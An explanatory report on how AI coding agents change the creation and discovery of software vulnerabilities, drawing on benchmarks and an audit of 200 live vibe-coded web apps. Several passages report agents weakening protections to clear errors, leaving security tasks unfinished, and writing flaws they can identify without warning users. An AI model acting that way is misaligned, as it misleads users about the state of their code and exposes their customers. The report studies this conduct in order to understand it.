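# How AI-generated software changes the finding and fixing of security flaws

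## How software flaws are made, noticed, reported and fixed

A software vulnerability is a mistake or omission in a program that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as read another customer's records. A programmer, or nowadays an AI system, introduces the flaw when writing the code. Someone later notices it through a complaint, a test, a researcher's investigation or an attack, and reports it to the program's maintainers, who confirm that it is real and write a fix. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the corrected version. Any of these steps can fail, and anyone who finds the flaw can exploit it on systems that don't yet have the fix.

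AI systems now write a large and growing share of new code, often faster than people can review it, and they also search existing code for flaws. Much of the new software has only a handful of users, so fewer people notice when it goes wrong.

### One site, two mistakes

For example, a guesthouse might have a small website where guests book rooms. When a logged-in guest clicks "My booking", the browser requests record 1041, the server fetches it from the database, and the page shows the guest's name, telephone number, home address and dates. The page works, but the server should also check that the record belongs to the logged-in guest, and refuse to send it if it doesn't. If the code omits that check, a guest who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address bar sees the next customer's details, and a short script can copy every record on the site.

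Suppose the site has a second mistake. The calendar code miscounts the nights of any stay that includes 29 February, and the page crashes when a guest tries to book one.

Both mistakes are defects, or bugs, which make a program behave wrongly for some inputs. When a defect makes the program misbehave in use, the result is called a failure. The calendar defect causes a failure whenever a guest picks the wrong dates, and the guest notices at once because the booking does not go through. Unlike the missing check, the calendar defect is not a vulnerability, because although it costs the guesthouse money, it gives nobody access to anything.

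If a site doesn't check that a record belongs to the person requesting it, honest guests won't notice. They click their own links and get their own records, and the owner sees the same thing when he tests the site with his own account. The flaw appears only when someone requests another person's record. Even then the server returns a normal page with no error message, so the only person in a position to report the flaw is the one who has just read a stranger's address.

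Security specialists call this common kind of flaw broken access control, meaning that the code's checks on who may do what are missing or incomplete. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 live web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. Broken access control was the largest category they found, with 339 of 1,186 vulnerabilities. About three-quarters of those 339 were in code that runs on the server, where users can't see it. One of the audited applications, which belonged to a healthcare provider, had the same flaw as the guesthouse's and exposed a large volume of much more sensitive customer information.

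A vulnerability can arise without a wrong line of code. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a version of its programming tool Claude Code with a 59.8-megabyte debugging file that contained the tool's source code, roughly 512,000 lines. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) reports that the program itself worked as intended, but the packaging rule that should have kept the file out of the published version was missing or incomplete. Someone using the tool normally would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Chaofan Shou, an outside security researcher, noticed the file.

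### What brings a flaw to light

Flaws come to light in seven main ways, and the guesthouse's two mistakes fare very differently under them.

| Way of finding | How it works | The calendar crash | The missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | People use the program for its purpose and run into a failure | Found once a guest picks the dates | Almost never found |
| Testing | A developer runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right ones | Found if someone thinks of leap years | Found if someone tests one guest asking for another's record |
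| Code review | A second person reads new code before it goes live | Possibly found | Found if the reviewer asks what is absent |
| Static analysis | A tool checks the code for known faulty patterns without running it | Seldom found | Seldom found |
| Fuzzing | A tool feeds the program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and records crashes | Probably found | Seldom found, as nothing crashes |
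| Outside researchers | People unconnected with the maker probe the program, for a reward, for reputation or from curiosity | Of little interest to them | Found, if anyone bothers with so small a site |
| Attack | Someone exploits the flaw, and the damage gives it away | Does not arise | Found late, or never if the thief is quiet |

Automatic methods are poor at finding the missing check on the guesthouse's booking site. A static-analysis tool matches code against patterns, and the site contains no obviously faulty line to match. A general-purpose tool also has no information about which guest should see which record unless somebody writes a rule for it. Xie describes similar gaps around the Claude Code leak. Static-analysis tools such as Semgrep and CodeQL examine the code but not what goes into the published package. Secret scanners search for passwords and keys left in files, and dependency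 checkers compare a program's outside components with lists of known vulnerabilities. None of these tools would have stopped the leak, and none would be likely to flag the missing check.

A reader who understands what the program is for, which can now be an AI system, has a better chance. From the rest of the code, a model can work out that a booking belongs to a guest and that the server never checks whose booking it is. An AI-found report describes a defect that an AI system noticed first, usually by reading the code. A user report is a message to a program's makers from someone who met a problem while using it. Users will sooner or later report the calendar crash, but they were never likely to report the missing check, so a fall in user reports, if there is one, does not by itself mean that more flaws of this kind go unnoticed. It would first affect defects that users can notice, including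 those that are vulnerabilities.

### From report to installed patch

Reports of flaws go to a maintainer, a person who looks after a program, assesses the reports and issues fixes. A large open-source project may have dozens of maintainers. The only maintainer of the guesthouse's software is the owner, who may never have looked at the code.

The maintainer must first find out whether the report is true, which takes work. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, four AI auditors examined each of the 200 applications and produced 11,150 raw reports, many of which described the same flaw in different words. After merging the duplicates and keeping only flaws that AI had introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another AI agent then traced whether an outsider's input could reach each suspected weak point and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site, which left 1,287 candidates.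 Two of the researchers checked all of these by hand and kept 1,186. Most of the drop from the raw reports came from duplicates, which were inevitable with four auditors, but only a little over half of the distinct candidates turned out to be real, exploitable flaws. Identifying those took machine time and two people with security expertise, and a guesthouse owner who receives a list of candidates can't do that work.

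If the maintainer confirms the report, they write a patch, a change that removes the defect. For the booking site, the patch is a few lines of code that compare two names and refuse the request if they differ. Adding this check everywhere it is needed is harder, because the pages for cancelling a booking and printing an invoice may also lack it.

A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. How hard it is to install depends on where the software runs. The guesthouse's code sits on one server, so a single update protects every guest. If the owner had instead downloaded a booking program that four hundred guesthouses use, all four hundred owners would have to install the new version. Meanwhile, an attacker could find the flaw by comparing the old code with the published patch.

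For software that many people rely on, the finder or the maintainer may also request a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Deng and colleagues cite CVE-2025-48757, which resembles the guesthouse's flaw on a larger scale. It concerns websites built with Lovable, a service that generates web applications from a written description. The databases behind those sites lacked adequate rules about who could read which rows, so a visitor could obtain other users' data without logging in. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10. A one-off site like the guesthouse's will seldom get its own record, which is one of several limits on what the catalogue can show.

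### Coding agents and vibe coding

Ten years ago, the guesthouse owner would have hired a web designer or rented a standard booking service. Today he can tell a coding agent what site he wants and have the site online the same week. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input. Accepting the code largely unread is called vibe coding.

The term "vibe coding" comes from a post by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and experienced programmer. *Word*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list (O'Toole, 2025), dates the post to 2 February 2025. Karpathy described a way of programming that let him "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change the AI proposed without reading the lists of altered lines, and pasted error messages back without comment, which usually fixed the errors. He thought this "not too bad for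 throwaway weekend projects". Later that month, the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose, who cannot program, wrote about what he had built this way, including an app that suggests what to pack for his son's lunch based on the contents of his fridge.

Many people now use "vibe coding" for any programming with AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, argues for keeping the narrow sense. It uses "agentic programming" for cases where a programmer lets a model write all the code but reviews it and cares about its structure. The distinction matters for security because vibe coding in the narrow sense skips code review, one of the seven ways of finding a flaw. The entry recommends vibe coding for disposable software whose few users understand the risks. By that standard, Roose's lunch app is a good use of it, but the booking site is a poor one because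 it holds the addresses of strangers who don't know how the owner made it.

Pasting errors back to the AI also helps only with defects that produce an error message. When the calendar crashes, the owner pastes in the message and the agent repairs the code in a minute or two. The missing check produces no message, so the owner has nothing to paste. After a hundred rounds of this, a site can have no visible faults and still have its worst flaw.

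### How much code AI writes

The broadest recent figures come from a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide, which the software company JetBrains ran between May and July 2026. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (JetBrains, 2026) reports that respondents said agents had written, on average, about 47% of their previous month's work code without help. They said they had written about 38% themselves with some AI assistance and about 27% entirely on their own. (The shares add up to more than 100% because people answered in bands, such as 21–40%, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Around 22% of developers leave more than four-fifths of their code to agents, and one in five writes no code without AI. A companion post on the same survey (JetBrains, 2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily.

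AI companies are further along. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), an article on the company's share prospectus. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put the share at over 80% in May 2026 and in the low single digits in February 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Google's chief executive said AI's share of the company's new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, so it is not vibe coding in the narrow sense.

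A lower estimate comes from DX, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. It asked developers at more than 500 organisations about the first quarter of 2026 and estimated that about 30% of merged code, meaning code a team has accepted into its main program, was AI-generated. The DX figure is a few months older than the JetBrains one and excludes code that people generated and threw away, which may account for part of the gap. Both figures rest on developers' own guesses. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, which raises the percentage without a matching gain in useful work. This is a good reason to discount the figures as a measure of productivity, but a weaker one when the concern is security, because a low-value program can leak data as well as any other once it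 is online.

Code review has not sped up to match the increase in coding. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms through 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, and compared firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later. Coding agents raised the amount of coding, but much of the gain stalled at code review. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. This is partly reassuring, because it means people at these firms were still reading the code and objecting to it.

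These numbers don't include the guesthouse owner, who is not a professional developer, doesn't work for a software firm and has no reviewer to slow him down. The best indication of how many people are in his position comes from Lovable, which reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to Deng and colleagues. Most of these applications probably never reach the public. Of the 9,041 AI-built applications that Deng and colleagues collected, about 11% had a working public address. If the share were similar for Lovable, that service alone would still add about 11,000 live applications every day.

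### Three questions

Whether there are more flaws than before depends on how much code there is and on its vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines. If AI halved the density but tripled the amount of code, the total number of vulnerabilities would rise by half.

Whether fewer flaws are noticed depends partly on a program's exposure, the total amount of use it has had. If thirty guests a month each spend ten minutes on a guesthouse's booking site, the site gets five user-hours of exposure a month, and a defect that shows itself once in a hundred hours of use would take, on average, twenty months to appear. Machine search could make up for the missing users, or more than make up for them, if someone runs it on the site and someone at the guesthouse acts on the result.

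Researchers can observe a discovery rate, the number of vulnerabilities newly found per unit of time, use or search effort. From this rate alone, they can't infer the number of residual vulnerabilities, those still in a program that nobody has found. If people find 100 flaws in a year, there might have been 1,000 flaws, of which they found one in ten, or 4,000, of which they found one in forty. To distinguish between these cases, researchers need a separate measure of how hard people and machines were looking.

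## Why AI models write insecure code

People usually tell an AI model what a program should do, but not what it should prevent, so an insecure program can often meet the request as well as a secure one. The guesthouse owner asked for a page that shows guests their bookings, and a page can do that without checking that each booking belongs to the guest viewing it.

Researchers use controlled tests to measure how often models write insecure code. The results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from differences in the tests' design rather than differences in the models.

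### How a controlled test works

A controlled test needs a task that a programmer could solve securely or insecurely, the model's answer, and a way to tell whether the answer is secure. The booking page would make a good task. The researcher asks the model for a page that shows a guest's record, without mentioning security, and then checks the result with static analysis, an attack test or a formal proof.

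Researchers can run static analysis on hundreds of thousands of answers, but it would probably miss a flaw like the guesthouse's, and it flags some harmless code. In an attack test, the researcher starts the program, logs in as one guest and requests another guest's record. If the program returns the record, the flaw is real. However, the test covers only the attacks somebody thought to write.

Formally proving that code has a flaw means treating the code as arithmetic and looking for an input that makes it go wrong. For example, a program in the language C might read n whole numbers and store each in 4 bytes of memory, so it reserves 4 × n bytes. If the computer does this multiplication in 32 bits, any result of 4,294,967,296 or more wraps round and starts again from zero. For n = 1,073,741,825, the true answer is 4,294,967,300, which wraps round to 4. The program reserves 4 bytes and then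 writes more than a billion numbers into them, overwriting whatever lies beyond. Software called a solver can find such an n automatically, and that n proves the flaw exists.

Researchers also need to check that the code works, because a program that does nothing would pass every attack test. Stricter benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) therefore require code to pass both functional and security tests.

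### How tasks and judges change the result

Andročec's *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) reports that the first systematic test, in 2021, found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, wrote for high-risk tasks. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, has since run a larger series of tests. Its 2025 report, which Andročec also cites, found a known flaw in roughly 45% of answers from more than 100 models. The figure was again 45% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 44% in its *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026).

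In Veracode's test, each model completes 80 short functions, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw, and the company's own static-analysis tool checks the answers. In the spring update, models avoided weak encryption in 86% of the relevant tasks and SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types runs as a database command, in 82%. But they avoided cross-site scripting, in which one visitor's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, in only 15%, and log injection, in which an outsider forges entries in a program's records, in 13%. The headline figure of 45% insecure depends on Veracode's decision to give all four flaws equal weight. It would have been about 16% in a test of only the first two flaws and 86% in a test of only the last two, so it is a poor guide to how often typical generated code is flawed.

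Veracode also has a commercial interest in high figures. Its tasks are single functions, so the tool may flag code that would be safe in a complete program where another part cleans the visitor's text first.

The method used to judge the code can matter even more. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models 500 requests each for security-sensitive code, such as code that reads numbers into memory, stores passwords or builds database queries. Their company's tool, COBALT, which combines pattern matching with formal proof, found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 answers. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. It was 87% for tasks involving whole-number arithmetic and 25% for cryptography.

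In a smaller trial on 250 programs, COBALT flagged 65%, while two common scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged fewer than 8%. The six outside tools that Blain and Noiseux tried missed 88 of the 90 findings that COBALT had formally proved. Most of these were overflows like the one described above, which the scanners have no good way of detecting. So a low count from a scanner is weak evidence that code is safe.

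COBALT's count is probably too high, though. In the main study, it proved only 1,055 findings, which account for at most 30% of the answers. The rest of the 55.8% came from pattern matching. The overflow proofs also assume 32-bit arithmetic, but most servers now use 64-bit machines, where the same multiplication would usually give the right answer. And a proof that a dangerous number exists does not show that an outsider can get that number into the program. The researchers triggered six of seven flaws with test programs, but seven hand-picked cases can't establish the rate for thousands.

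AI judges can also give misleading results. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini write three office scripts each, then asked Claude Code to list up to five security problems in each script. It listed five for every script, 45 in total, so the raw count reflects the limit it was given. The limit also weakens the study's conclusion that the three models are about equally risky, because it pushes their scores together.

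### From ten lines to whole repositories

Short tasks leave out much of the work that coding agents now do. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 larger tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in existing projects. For each vulnerability, they removed the code around the flaw and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. The agent fills in missing functions in the smallest version of the task (155 lines removed on average), rewrites whole files in the next (1,782 lines), and rebuilds a substantial part of the project in the largest (4,120 lines). Hidden tests check whether the new code works and replay an attack on the original flaw.

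One of the vulnerabilities comes from a service that attaches storage to a computer by running a system command. The description includes what the command must do but omits the risk that a user might insert a second command into it.

The six agents, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but much less of it was also secure. Claude Fable 5 did best, producing code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of the tasks, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Agents almost never avoided flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as the guesthouse's missing check.

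Models do much better on short tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) tested Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks from CWEval, a benchmark whose answers average about ten lines. Without security instructions, 86.7% of the answers were both functional and secure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is not a stronger class of model than Claude Fable 5, so the gap between 87% and 25% must come mostly from the tasks.

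Wu and colleagues picked the harder benchmark's tasks to provoke flaws. They ranked candidates from public CVE records by project size and by how many files and lines the original fix had changed, then took the hardest. Every task also gives the agent a chance to introduce a vulnerability, whereas much ordinary code does not. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of how much everyday generated code is secure. It also doesn't show that agents are worse than people, since the projects' own developers had introduced a vulnerability in all 150 cases. The result still matters because an attacker needs only one flaw. A model that handles risky code badly will produce insecure systems even if most of its lines are harmless.

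### Whether newer models do better

In Veracode's tests, the share of answers without a known flaw stayed between 45% and 55% from 2023 to early 2026, while the share with valid syntax rose from about 50% to 95%. GPT-5.5 came first in the later 2026 report with 68% of its answers secure, below the previous year's leader at 72%. Models that reason step by step before answering did slightly better than others, at 56% against 51%, and model size made almost no difference.

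A newer model can do worse than an older one from the same company. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 requests that invite known flaws and scanned the resulting Python code. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a clean first draft 54% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 47% of the time, but the later Sonnet 5 did so only 35% of the time. These results again rely on scanners, so some of the differences may come from how the models lay out their code rather than how secure it is.

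Results on short tasks are more encouraging. On CWEval, Al Mamun and Uddin found that 29% of the working answers from four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, failed the security tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed either the security test or the test of whether the code works in only about 13% of its tasks. The two sets of tasks differ somewhat, but recent models seem to avoid most textbook flaws when the whole problem is short enough to fit on a screen.

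No comparable improvement is visible for larger jobs. Andročec reports that in SusVibes, a 2025 benchmark of feature requests in real projects, a leading agent solved 61% of the tasks but solved only 10.5% securely. The higher figure of 25.1% for Claude Fable 5 comes from different tasks, so it may not reflect progress.

### Comparison with human code

A 45% rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people make the same mistakes, and most of these tests have no human baseline. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares AI-generated code with 787,562 functions that people wrote for open-source projects. The study gave three AI models the short description of each function, then scanned the human and AI versions with Semgrep. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security finding.

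| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

All the rates are far below 45% because these functions are ordinary code that wasn't selected for security risk. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more findings than the human ones. Much of the excess in Python came from code that lets outsiders run system commands. In Java, DeepSeek-Coder's high rate came largely from leftover debugging code and sensitive data written to logs, which are real faults but usually less serious than letting outsiders run commands.

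In C, the human code had more of the most serious findings (13,565 against 5,941 for OpenAI's model), mainly because people made more of the classic memory errors. Qwen's rate in C was low partly because about 16% of its answers were empty or malformed, which left the scanner nothing to flag.

The comparison somewhat favors the human programmers, who knew the whole project, while the models received only a description of one function. Other people had also probably reviewed and repaired much of the human code since it was written. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, which Improta and colleagues attribute partly to missing error handling and input checks.

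Because the three models are old, the study also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks that the earlier models had handled badly. Its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java. Its code had security findings in 30.2% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% for human code. The difference was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline in C and too small to be reliable in Java. Python was the only language in which high-severity findings were more common in the model's code than in human code.

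Experiments with programmers give mixed results too. Andročec cites two. In one, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. In the other, on a task in C, the assistant made little difference. The evidence suggests that AI code is somewhat less secure than human code in some languages, mostly when the human code was written with context and reviewed. The guesthouse owner can't write code, so his realistic alternatives are hiring a designer or using a standard booking service, and these studies don't test either.

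### Asking for secure code

If models write insecure code because nobody asks them for secure code, asking should help. Andročec tested this in August 2026 by having Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, build six web applications, including a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard. Claude Code then built each one again from the same description with a list of security requirements added. The list was the same for all six and did not hint at the likely flaws of any particular application.

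Scanners, simulated attacks and manual tests produced 85 candidate findings, of which Andročec rejected ten as false alarms. The plain versions had 51 confirmed findings and the security-minded versions had 24, with fewer in the security-minded version of every pair. All 13 findings of critical or high severity were in the plain versions. In one of these findings, the key that protects users' login tokens was written into the code, so anyone who knew the key could pose as any user. Only manual testing confirmed that flaw, while the most severe automated alert was a false alarm.

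The study also shows that any single detection method misses many flaws. Of the 75 confirmed flaws, 28 were found only by static analysis, 24 only by simulated attacks and 11 only by manual tests. More than one method found the remaining 12. About one in eight findings was a false alarm, so false alarms inflate the count much less than relying on one method reduces it. But one person judged all the findings, and each application was built only once per request, so chance may explain part of the difference.

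Andročec (2026) then repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. Two coding agents (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5) each built applications from 100 descriptions, once with a paragraph of security requirements in the request and once without. The 400 applications produced 6,721 scanner findings, none of which he confirmed by attack. Adding the security paragraph reduced findings per application by 35%, with similar results for both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

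In the larger experiment, the security-minded applications had more high-severity findings in total than the plain ones, 398 against 301, which overturned one conclusion of the smaller experiment. The security paragraph asks for features such as strong password storage and secure sessions, and the agents provided them by installing third-party packages. The number of packages per application roughly doubled, and some of the packages relied on components with known vulnerabilities. Agents even added login or session packages to applications that had no user accounts.

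Three packages accounted for all the high-severity warnings that came with newly added packages in the JavaScript applications. Twelve of the applications used only alternatives to these three packages, and they had no high-severity warnings. Naming suitable packages in the request might therefore prevent most of these warnings, although 12 applications are too few to be sure.

Other tests found smaller benefits. Blain and Noiseux told five models to follow good security practice, and the share of vulnerable answers fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, with almost no change for memory tasks. Al Mamun and Uddin report that a security instruction raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's share of working and secure answers from 86.7% to 87.9%. Andročec offers a plausible explanation. His paragraph of instructions mostly improved settings that apply to an entire application, such as secure cookies and protective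 page headers, which an agent can choose when it builds from nothing. A ten-line function has no such settings, and in an existing project somebody has already chosen them.

Asking the model to repair its code afterwards helps more, but it can create new flaws. In Surikov's experiment, giving the models a list of problems to fix cut scanner findings by 42% on average, or 57% if the list included the scanners' own results. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a kind of finding the code didn't have before. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reports the same side effect in five other models, often because the added input checks were faulty. Further training on secure examples worked better than any wording of the request, but no method removed every weakness.

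### Knowing about a flaw and writing it anyway

Lack of knowledge explains only part of the problem, because models often fail to apply what they know when they write code. Blain and Noiseux took 89 programs with formally proved flaws and asked the model that had written each one to review it. The models identified the vulnerability in 70 of them (78.7%). All the programs were flawed, so the study didn't measure how often the models would raise a false alarm about sound code.

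Models may write insecure code because of how they are trained. Veracode argues that they learn from public code full of old, insecure practices, and that developers reward them for code that works, even though insecure code usually works too. It suggests that old examples explain why only 29% of the Java answers were secure, compared with 57% to 62% in the other three languages. This is plausible, but Veracode did not test it by changing a model's training data.

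Direct experimental evidence supports another cause, the code already in the project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on identical tasks and changed only the security of the surrounding code.

In the first experiment, agents wrote 96 small server applications, either in an empty project or next to up to five finished applications that they didn't need for the task. Compared with the empty project, insecure neighbours lowered the share of applications that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, while secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. Neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new application made little consistent difference, which suggests that the agents copied specific patterns rather than simply becoming careless around bad code.

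The second experiment used 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed. The researchers removed the code there and asked the agent to write it again. The project contained similar code elsewhere, which either included the necessary safety check or lacked it. An answer counted as secure if the project still compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer did.

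All five models did much worse when the similar code was insecure, by 35.4 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure answers fell from 91% to 42%. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also copied flaws. The effect was probably larger than in the first experiment because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the job.

Warnings reduced the copying but did not stop it. Telling models to follow the project's style, a normal request from developers, widened the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code to 39 to 55 points, depending on the model. With a general security reminder or a warning not to copy bugs, the gap was still 11 to 32 points.

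Sun and colleagues then asked three of the models whether the flawed code they had just written contained any bugs, and the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models why they had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases the models replied that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Such explanations may not describe what happened inside a model, but here they agree with the experiment. The models rarely warned the user without being asked. GPT-6 Astra never did, and Claude Opus 5.5 did in about 12% of its flawed answers.

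The guesthouse's site could go wrong in the same way. If the owner asks for a page where guests can cancel a booking, the AI would probably base it on the page that displays bookings, which lacks the ownership check. The cancellation page would then lack the check too, and the AI might use both pages as examples when it writes the invoice page.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a code base could steadily become less secure as agents add to it and people review less. However, their experiments cover only one round of additions, and agents copy secure code as well as insecure code. As a rough illustration, suppose new code is 91% secure when all the similar existing code is secure, 42% secure when none of it is, and proportionally in between. A project that starts fully secure will then decline towards about 82%, the level at which new code is as secure as the existing code. A project that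 starts below that level will improve towards it. Without review, even a careful team's project would eventually have flaws in nearly a fifth of its security-critical places. It is therefore better to fix known flaws before asking an agent to extend the code around them.

### Flaws per line and flaws in total

Even a precise failure rate would not show whether software as a whole is becoming less secure, because the volume of code is growing too. Comparisons between models and people also depend on whether security findings are counted per function or per line. In the comparison by Improta and colleagues, C code from OpenAI's model had fewer findings than human-written code for the same set of functions, 48,222 against 58,061. But the model's functions were much shorter. Estimating total lines from the number of functions and their average length gives roughly 12 findings per thousand lines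 for the model and 8 for people.

The number of flaws per function is more useful to someone who needs a fixed set of functions, provided the shorter versions do the same job. Vulnerability density is useful for estimating the flaws in a code base of known size. Neither figure accounts for the extra programs people build because building software has become easier.

That extra volume can outweigh an improvement in quality. The security paragraph in Andročec's larger experiment cut findings per application by 35%, so a team that used it would have as many findings as before if it built 54% more applications. After Anthropic's 45-fold rise in code per engineer, flaws per line would have to fall by about 98% to keep the number of new flaws per engineer constant.

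## Flaws found in generated applications already online

Deng and colleagues audited applications that people had built for their own purposes and put online, where a flaw can expose real customers. In most of the tests above, researchers requested the code themselves and nobody relied on it.

### How the audit worked

AI-built applications carry no label, so the researchers searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for traces that coding agents leave. Claude Code, for example, creates a settings folder named after itself, and Lovable writes its name into the page's hidden header. The search found 74,800 projects. The researchers then removed those that were very small, very large, undocumented or meant as tutorials, which left 38,078.

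The researchers then read each project's history. They counted an application as vibe-coded only if an agent had made the first commit (a recorded change to the code) and at least 90% of all commits and lines. This left 9,041 applications, 96% of which were web applications.

The 90% rule measures who wrote the code, so an application could meet it even if a developer reviewed every change. But the median application has 8,254 lines and took just over eight days from first commit to last, which left little time to read the code carefully.

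The researchers drew 200 web applications at random from the 984 that had a working public address. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every sampled application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. The audits took about 39 minutes of computing per application.

The filtering described earlier reduced 11,150 raw reports to 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities. During this filtering, a validation agent dropped 838 candidates because it found no way to exploit them, and the two researchers who checked the rest had to agree on each case.

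### Nine in ten had a flaw

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. Given the sample size, the true share among similar applications is probably between 86% and 94%. The vulnerable applications had a median of six flaws. The researchers rated 65.77% of the flaws Critical or High, the top two of four grades, and 9% Low. Broken access control affected 64% of the applications. Injection, in which an outsider's text runs as a command or code, affected 54%, and faulty login or session checks affected 52%.

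Larger applications had more flaws but fewer per line. The 15 smallest, with up to 5,000 lines, averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities, or 0.85 per thousand lines. The 24 largest, with more than 20,000 lines, averaged 12.4, or 0.22 per thousand. The rate may be lower in large applications because much of their code is page layout, which offers few chances for a serious mistake, or because the auditors overlooked more flaws in them. A small program like the guesthouse's booking site isn't necessarily safe.

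The overall density was 0.41 flaws per thousand lines, far below the roughly 8 to 12 scanner findings per thousand lines of C code in the comparison with human programmers. The two figures are hard to compare because the languages differ and a scanner finding is a suspicious pattern, while Deng and colleagues counted only flaws they judged exploitable on the live site.

### Eight ways the flaws got in

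Two of the researchers read the faulty code, the commits that produced it and any comments beside it to find out how the flaws arose. They sorted the flaws into eight failure modes in three classes. In a memory defect, the agent loses track of a security requirement as the project grows. In an objective defect, it prioritises getting the application to run over keeping it secure. In a knowledge defect, the agent or the user fails to recognise what security requires.

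| Class | Failure mode | What happens | Flaws | Critical or High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place but not in others that need it | 110 | 66% |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | The agent postpones a security task and never returns to it | 50 | 90% |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The agent takes a shortcut that is good enough for a demonstration | 174 | 79% |
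| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The agent clears an error by weakening a protection | 100 | 77% |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code breaks a rule that the request did not mention | 658 | 58% |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The agent leaves a necessary step to a user who doesn't know about it | 72 | 67% |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code relies on something invented, such as a non-existent encryption function | 13 | Not given |
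| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The user asks for something unsafe and gets it | 9 | 100% |

The server of one video-processing application has a separate address, called a route, for each task, such as extracting still frames or transcribing speech. The agent added a new group of routes and a check that rejects any request without an access key. It applied the check only to the new routes, so eleven older ones still accepted requests from anyone.

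In another application, the agent wrote the login code before the database had a field for passwords. The server looks up the email address a visitor types and logs the visitor in as that person. According to a comment beside the code, a password check should be added once the field exists, and the server should just log people in for now. Nobody added the check, so anyone who knows a customer's email address can get into that customer's account on the live application. Legitimate users would notice the flaw only if they mistyped their password and still got in.

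Hidden security rules account for 55% of the flaws, and the guesthouse's missing check is a flaw of this type. This agrees with the benchmark of larger tasks described earlier, in which agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on an unstated policy.

The shares of the other modes are less certain, because the researchers could rarely see what the user had asked for. They found an insecure instruction only if it remained in the project's files. In one such case, the owner had told the agent to disguise a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. Some flaws attributed to hidden rules or demonstration shortcuts may have come from similar requests.

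### Replaying the mistakes

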